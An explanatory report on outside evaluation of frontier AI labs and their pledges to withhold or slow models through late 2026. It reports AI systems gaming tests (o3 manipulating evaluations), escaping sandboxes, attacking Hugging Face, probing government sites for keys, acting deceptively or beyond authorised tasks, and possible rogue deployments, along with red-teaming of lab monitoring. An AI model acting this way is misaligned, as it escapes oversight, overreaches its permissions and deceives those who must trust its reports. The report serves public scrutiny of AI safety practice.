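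The companies granted only part of what the researchers asked for. According to the researchers, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing protection for security research to cover model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. Anthropic and Meta had similar policies but kept sole discretion over who was acting in good faith, so a researcher could not be sure of protection beforehand. A year later, Longpre and many of the same colleagues were still asking for safe harbours in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). METR and Apollo Research test by invitation, which a company can withdraw. Large developers have been slower to accept testing by researchers they have not invited.

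### Early access to a model

An evaluator with early access can test a model while the company still has time to fix it or hold it back. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades developers on safety, OpenAI listed the testers of its model o3 as the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and release candidates.

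Outside evaluators did not always have much time to test models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* describes METR's complaint that it had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with the earlier o1. METR still found o3 manipulating tests in its own favour, but it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

The practice continued with later models. METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. In the summer of 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's assessment of the same model for deception and sabotage. METR also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release that September.

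Releases without an outside test are harder to identify, because companies rarely announce that no outsider tested a model. xAI published no model card when it released Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Outsiders may have tested these models, but the public had no results to read.

Even a long period of early access misses some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time, for example by corrupting its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

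In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face after a model got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

### Reading the company's own evidence

An evaluator who sees internal documents can check a company's argument as well as its model. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR asked questions and received more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review changed several times as a result. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance, but acknowledged that its methods would not have stopped a developer from gaming the review.

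The next year METR was much less satisfied with Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which included a section on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) found in its original review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. An evaluator could hardly have made that criticism without the underlying evidence. The weakness of this kind of review is that the company chooses which documents to hand over. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave its internal tests, monitoring and survey data out of the public report.

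In February and March 2026 METR extended this kind of review to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one that was hard to shut down.

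The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. METR also admitted that it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It rarely fought redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to its assessment.

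### Three promises in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, as part of a wider plan on the pace of AI, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the company with many of the tools and records its staff use. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not its rivals agreed, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

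On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord has four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the safeguards work, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legal duty, and the companies already followed several of these practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei said it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

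The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that six countries and ten companies had signed. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that signed can decide for itself when testing is appropriate, so the testing promise would be hard to break.

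| Text | What it asks for from outsiders | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pledge, September | Continuous, employee-like access for embedded evaluators | Anthropic; Altman then promised the same for OpenAI |
| White House Accord, 29 September | An independent auditor or evaluator to assess the company's controls | Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Testing "where appropriate" | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta |

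Only the September pledge calls for embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work, and OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes programmes only at these two companies. Google and Meta had opened their internal models to METR earlier in the year, but only for a single exercise lasting about a month.

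### METR inside Anthropic

METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR's larger project there began on 12 August, a month before the public pledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

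METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could well be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The project also showed what an evaluator can learn from private records. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk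 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Readers could not check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since faster AI research was the danger under assessment, but it would also justify redacting almost anything that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors for commercial reasons.

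The redactions did not hide the conclusion, which was awkward for Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported beforehand that the company could not veto METR's findings. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table describing the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is independent but falls well short of evidence that other scientists can examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Congress could then read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's rivals.

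Anthropic's filing about its research threshold came five days after METR published its finding. The filing relied on expectations about future models, so METR's finding may not have caused it, but the timing makes some influence plausible.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, while METR was still working in Anthropic's offices, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

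The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The dispute cannot be settled without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still share something the company has not cleared. Whoever is right, outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may say less after colleagues have lost their jobs in a dispute that involved METR. OpenAI maintained relations with METR. On 22 October METR reported that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another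 safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new weaknesses in it.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

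Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is less clearly an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

The terms of three of the projects differ as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
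|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal data on research and computing power, and interviews with staff | Selected models, checkpoints and training data, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

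Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. The public can't read the complete findings, but they will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

The rules about conversations are the most restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Such rules could protect staff from accidentally breaking a confidentiality policy, a real concern after October, but they also let the company know who is talking to the evaluators. Sydney Von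 Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. This may happen, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to reach a definite answer. Apollo Research could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

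### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR's team is small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, whereas a bank can't expel a government supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

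METR's published work partly answers this criticism. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, and in November it published a less reassuring figure than the one Anthropic had given the public. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do either. But the objection about power stands, because a company can replace its evaluator more easily than METR can replace a company like Anthropic. METR's own account of what it left out of the spring report supports this objection.

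Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature. A financial auditor compares accounts with settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to disprove. Under the accord, an auditor judges whether a company's controls work, but there is no agreed test for deciding that. Until such tests exist, outsiders need to see the evidence as well as the evaluator's verdict, so heavy redaction does more damage than it would in accounting.

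### What moved the developers

Non-profits did the most to shape outside testing, and in this case small organisations clearly changed what large ones did. ARC Evals was testing models before the government institutes existed, and METR argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release. Before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic had given METR access to its documents, and four large developers had given access to their internal models. The influence spread partly through personal ties, since Barnes came from OpenAI and many evaluators know the people they evaluate. Those ties also lead critics to doubt the evaluators' independence.

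The incidents better explain why outside evaluators gained deeper access so quickly in the second half of 2026. METR's long stay at Anthropic began within weeks of the first reports of AI systems breaking into other companies, and Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field. Mowshowitz describes that promise as a response to Anthropic's. If so, it is one of the better examples of Amodei's race to the top, because the practice, the rival and the date can all be identified. Two months later, OpenAI delivered something weaker than Altman had promised.

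Government pressure seems to have mattered less for embedded access. Both pledges came before the White House Accord and went further than it does. The accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to do less, because OpenAI presented its pilots as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Kraft similarly chose the less strict Rainforest Alliance label. But the accord did produce a public commitment to outside scrutiny from Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, which critics can now cite.

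| Developer | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Practised | Admitted METR and let it publish an awkward conclusion, but removed most of the best evidence |
| OpenAI | Practised for tests before release; practised in part for embedded access | Has used outside testers since GPT-4, but its pilots fall short of Altman's promise |
| Google and Meta | Practised in part | Opened internal models to METR in early 2026 and signed the accord |
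| Microsoft | At least endorsed | Signed the Paris Call |
| NVIDIA and xAI | At least endorsed | Signed the accord |

Anthropic comes closest to the highest level, because METR contradicted its public account while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But a finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before may have attracted as many investors as it worried, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, this hurt the company.

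Neither California's SB 53 nor the European code of practice requires developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model, but does not require them to use any. The European code generally expects signatories to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

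## Pledges to withhold, stop or slow down

An outside evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous protects people only if the developer acts on it by holding something back. The developer can withhold a finished model from the public or hold back development of a more capable one. A company that withholds a release loses sales, and one that holds back development can lose its lead to rivals that keep working. Withholding a release also doesn't reduce the dangers of internal use that Apollo Research described.

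### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI had about a hundred staff when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The language model could continue almost any passage in fluent English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions and kept the training data private. It released the larger versions over the next nine months.

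| Date in 2019 | Version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI called this staged release an experiment. Before each larger model became public, its staff and outside partners could study how people used the smaller one, and researchers had time to build detectors.

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at NVIDIA, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, because others could not reproduce its results. Some suspected a publicity stunt, especially because journalists had tried the full model before most academics could. The delay was also easy to get around. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

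OpenAI's follow-up report was *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave text from the largest version of GPT-2 an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised the largest version's text about 95 per cent of the time, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone.

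OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full GPT-2 model. Staged release may have helped, but it is more likely that the model was never very dangerous, because no obvious wave of misuse followed the Brown graduates' copy or the full release.

The practice spread a little. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, then a small startup, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted a similar approach. OpenAI also spoke with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and concluded that coordination over publication was difficult but possible.

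### Large developers withhold, then compete

Google and Microsoft also kept their strongest language models private for the next few years. In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena but offered no public demonstration, citing the difficulty of making it safe and free of bias. A month later Microsoft showed Turing-NLG, more than ten times the size of GPT-2, only to a small group of academics. Both companies had reasons for caution that were unrelated to OpenAI. In 2016 users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its launch.

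Google became less cautious about releasing chatbots once holding back threatened its business. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within ten weeks Google announced Bard, a public chatbot built on technology it had previously held back.

Anthropic finished the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, when the company was little more than a year old. It used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic gave up a chance to release the first popular chatbot, but its restraint did not delay the AI race by much, because OpenAI launched one in November 2022. Anthropic began selling access to Claude in March 2023, after rivals had similar products.

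OpenAI's caution became hard to distinguish from its commercial interests, because a company that sells access to a model has a reason to keep the weights private even if the model is harmless. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through an online service, and in 2023 it withheld technical details of GPT-4, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

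Meta tried a middle course in February 2023, when it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to criticise how the company had handled the release.

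Meta then released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, with the list of banned uses described earlier. It had withheld its speech model Voicebox only a month before, so it had not stopped withholding models altogether. But LLaMA showed a weakness in giving weights to a large group of approved people, since a single leak ends the restriction for good.

### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it first to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI had also wanted to give defenders time when it released GPT-2 in stages, but the danger of Mythos Preview was much easier to demonstrate, because testers can check whether an attack on a program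 works.

By November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. It offered the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations that apply to use it for security or biomedical research. Keeping the norm this way loses a company much less revenue, since it can restrict a model and still sell it to most customers.

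Anthropic later paused the public release of some newer models because its misuse filters did not meet the standard it wanted for more powerful systems, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language article. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved testing and monitoring. Limits on internal use are rarer because they slow the company's own work.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised. These faults would annoy customers as well as endanger the public, so OpenAI also had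 a commercial reason to hold the model back. Still, missing a planned launch in a close race is expensive. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### A promise to stop competing

The most demanding promise by any AI developer is probably a clause in the OpenAI Charter of April 2018. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger for this might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

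No large developer is known to have adopted the clause, and OpenAI has never publicly invoked it. It would also be hard to show that OpenAI has broken it, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. By September 2026, the critic Karpf thought Anthropic was "beating OpenAI at its own game" (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026), but OpenAI continued to prepare rival models.

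In 2018 OpenAI treated late competition as the danger. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, instead credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI's new proposal asks every laboratory to accept common limits, so OpenAI would never have to step aside for another.

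### Two calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

No leading developer announced a pause in response to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI had only just released GPT-4, so it gave up nothing by waiting. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before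 the six months were over.

Amodei (2026) still thinks the idea was premature, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but extra time could also have gone into laws and security, which didn't depend on having better models to study.

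The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025, when it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, but the chief executives of the leading developers did not. Two weeks later Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence". It promised to keep its systems under human control but did not wait for scientific agreement or public support.

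### The slowdown becomes respectable

The first large appeal from inside the industry came in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask their employers to stop. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan.

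According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki called for frontier safety frameworks to become widely mandated, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He also wanted regulators to make companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

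Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He had two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him how a large group of AI agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

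Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to take enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, but he didn't want them to halt training. For the last step, he proposed starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A speed limit on self-improving AI would be much harder to agree on. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

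Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably. Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down even before the essay. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the consensus came after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat to humanity. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

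These events are poor evidence that the earlier open letters persuaded the companies. Amodei mentioned the 2023 idea only to reject it, and his reasons were recent. There is better evidence that the employees' statement had influence, because Amodei took his essay's title from it and linked to it. The statement also fits DiMaggio and Powell's theory, since researchers at rival companies signed it before their chief executives adopted its language.

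Government pressure can't explain the change, at least in the United States. In late September, President Trump told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei asked anyone to. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed testing environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It also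 put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it experimented at a smaller scale.

OpenAI slowed down partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The company had promised to halt development at that level. The framework therefore seems to have had some influence on a costly decision, although OpenAI described the slowdown as temporary and later released Astra.

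Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported another escape in September, despite the new safeguards. On 25 September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. In one case they found developer keys for a Department of Education service, though they gathered only public information. Hours later, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again.

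Both pauses came after alarming incidents, and the second came on a day when OpenAI faced embarrassing questions about government websites. A company in that position might pause to protect its reputation or avoid legal trouble. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It has not published a figure, but it also put off selling shares to the public until after 2026 while it worked on safety.

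OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a model quickly. According to InfoQ, a central system called Control Room tracks the models running in its research environment and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a manager's order. If Control Room fails, the models it tracks stop producing output.

### What Anthropic delayed

In his second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend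 it if necessary.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. If training ended on 1 March, for example, a researcher could use the model at once to look for security flaws but would have to wait until 15 March to use it to design a better training method. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

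Anthropic's other measures are harder to present as a natural break in its schedule. InfoQ reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others. The company now trains and runs its most sensitive models in tightly restricted computing clusters, and has begun checking how important new algorithms affect alignment and monitoring before using them in training.

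Nobody outside Anthropic has yet confirmed that the delay changed its schedule. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That is somewhat reassuring, but METR's embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the original training schedule.

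### How much time the delays buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. The group's median estimates were as follows:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
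|---|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods when pretraining begins and recover most of the lost time. The effect of a waiting period accumulates because it applies again to each new AI model.

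These estimates are very uncertain because they depend on how quickly AI will speed up its own development. They also measure only the delay in capabilities. Anthropic says it is using the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, which would be worthwhile even if the next model arrived no later.

Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. They disagree partly about how long safety research will take. Amodei hopes to learn a lot in an extra year or two, whereas Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China.

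### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's second essay. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. For each piece of a test text, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the logarithm of the perplexity is

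−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

so a lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Pachocki published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's later models have fallen below 0.8. After OpenAI began to use a model that scored about 0.76, its researchers saw AI solve a succession of open mathematical problems.

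Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on a score for predicting text and promise not to go below it until they reached a stated milestone in monitoring. This is an if-then commitment that would bind the whole industry. Companies would first have to agree on a test text and a way of dividing it into pieces, since both affect the score. They would also have to allow for skills that a model gains after pretraining, which the score may not reflect.

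The proposal lacks the parts that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That description is fair to the principles until somebody agrees on a number, but too harsh on Pachocki's measure, which is more precise than most industry promises.

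The leading developers' records on both kinds of restraint are as follows:

| Developer | Holding back releases | Holding back development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kept when costly: shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept when costly, by its own account: paused training twice after incidents |
| Anthropic | Practised: restricted Mythos and paused newer releases | Practised in part: announced a delay until at least January and a 14-day wait |
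| Google | Practised until ChatGPT made waiting expensive | Endorsed by Hassabis |
| Meta | Practised unevenly: withheld Voicebox but released Llama 2 openly | No known commitment |
| xAI | No known commitment | Endorsed by Musk |

The sequence of events doesn't fit a simple race to the top led by Anthropic. OpenAI paused training months before Anthropic delayed its own, and Amodei acknowledges in his second essay that OpenAI began assessing the risks of internal training and deployment that summer. The two companies seem to have influenced each other and reacted to the same incidents. Both were dominant developers by then, so even if one copied the other, the norm was no longer spreading from a small firm to a large one.

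### Who gains from a slower race

A call to slow down is easier to trust when it comes from someone who would lose by slowing down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic was winning that race. The company had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leading company would stay ahead.

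David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Amodei of trying to burden smaller competitors. According to InfoQ, Sacks said that model legislation Anthropic had circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Sacks said the definition also counted later training, so a startup that adapted a large open model could face audits and embedded evaluators meant for companies like Anthropic.

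Amodei has said Anthropic supports rules that apply only or disproportionately to frontier companies. If Sacks described the draft correctly, its definition alone would not target frontier companies this way. Adding a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would largely do so.

Competition law is another difficulty, because rivals that agree to limit what they produce may look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. This helps to explain why both companies ask for legislation, but a law that makes coordination legal could also protect the companies that coordinate.

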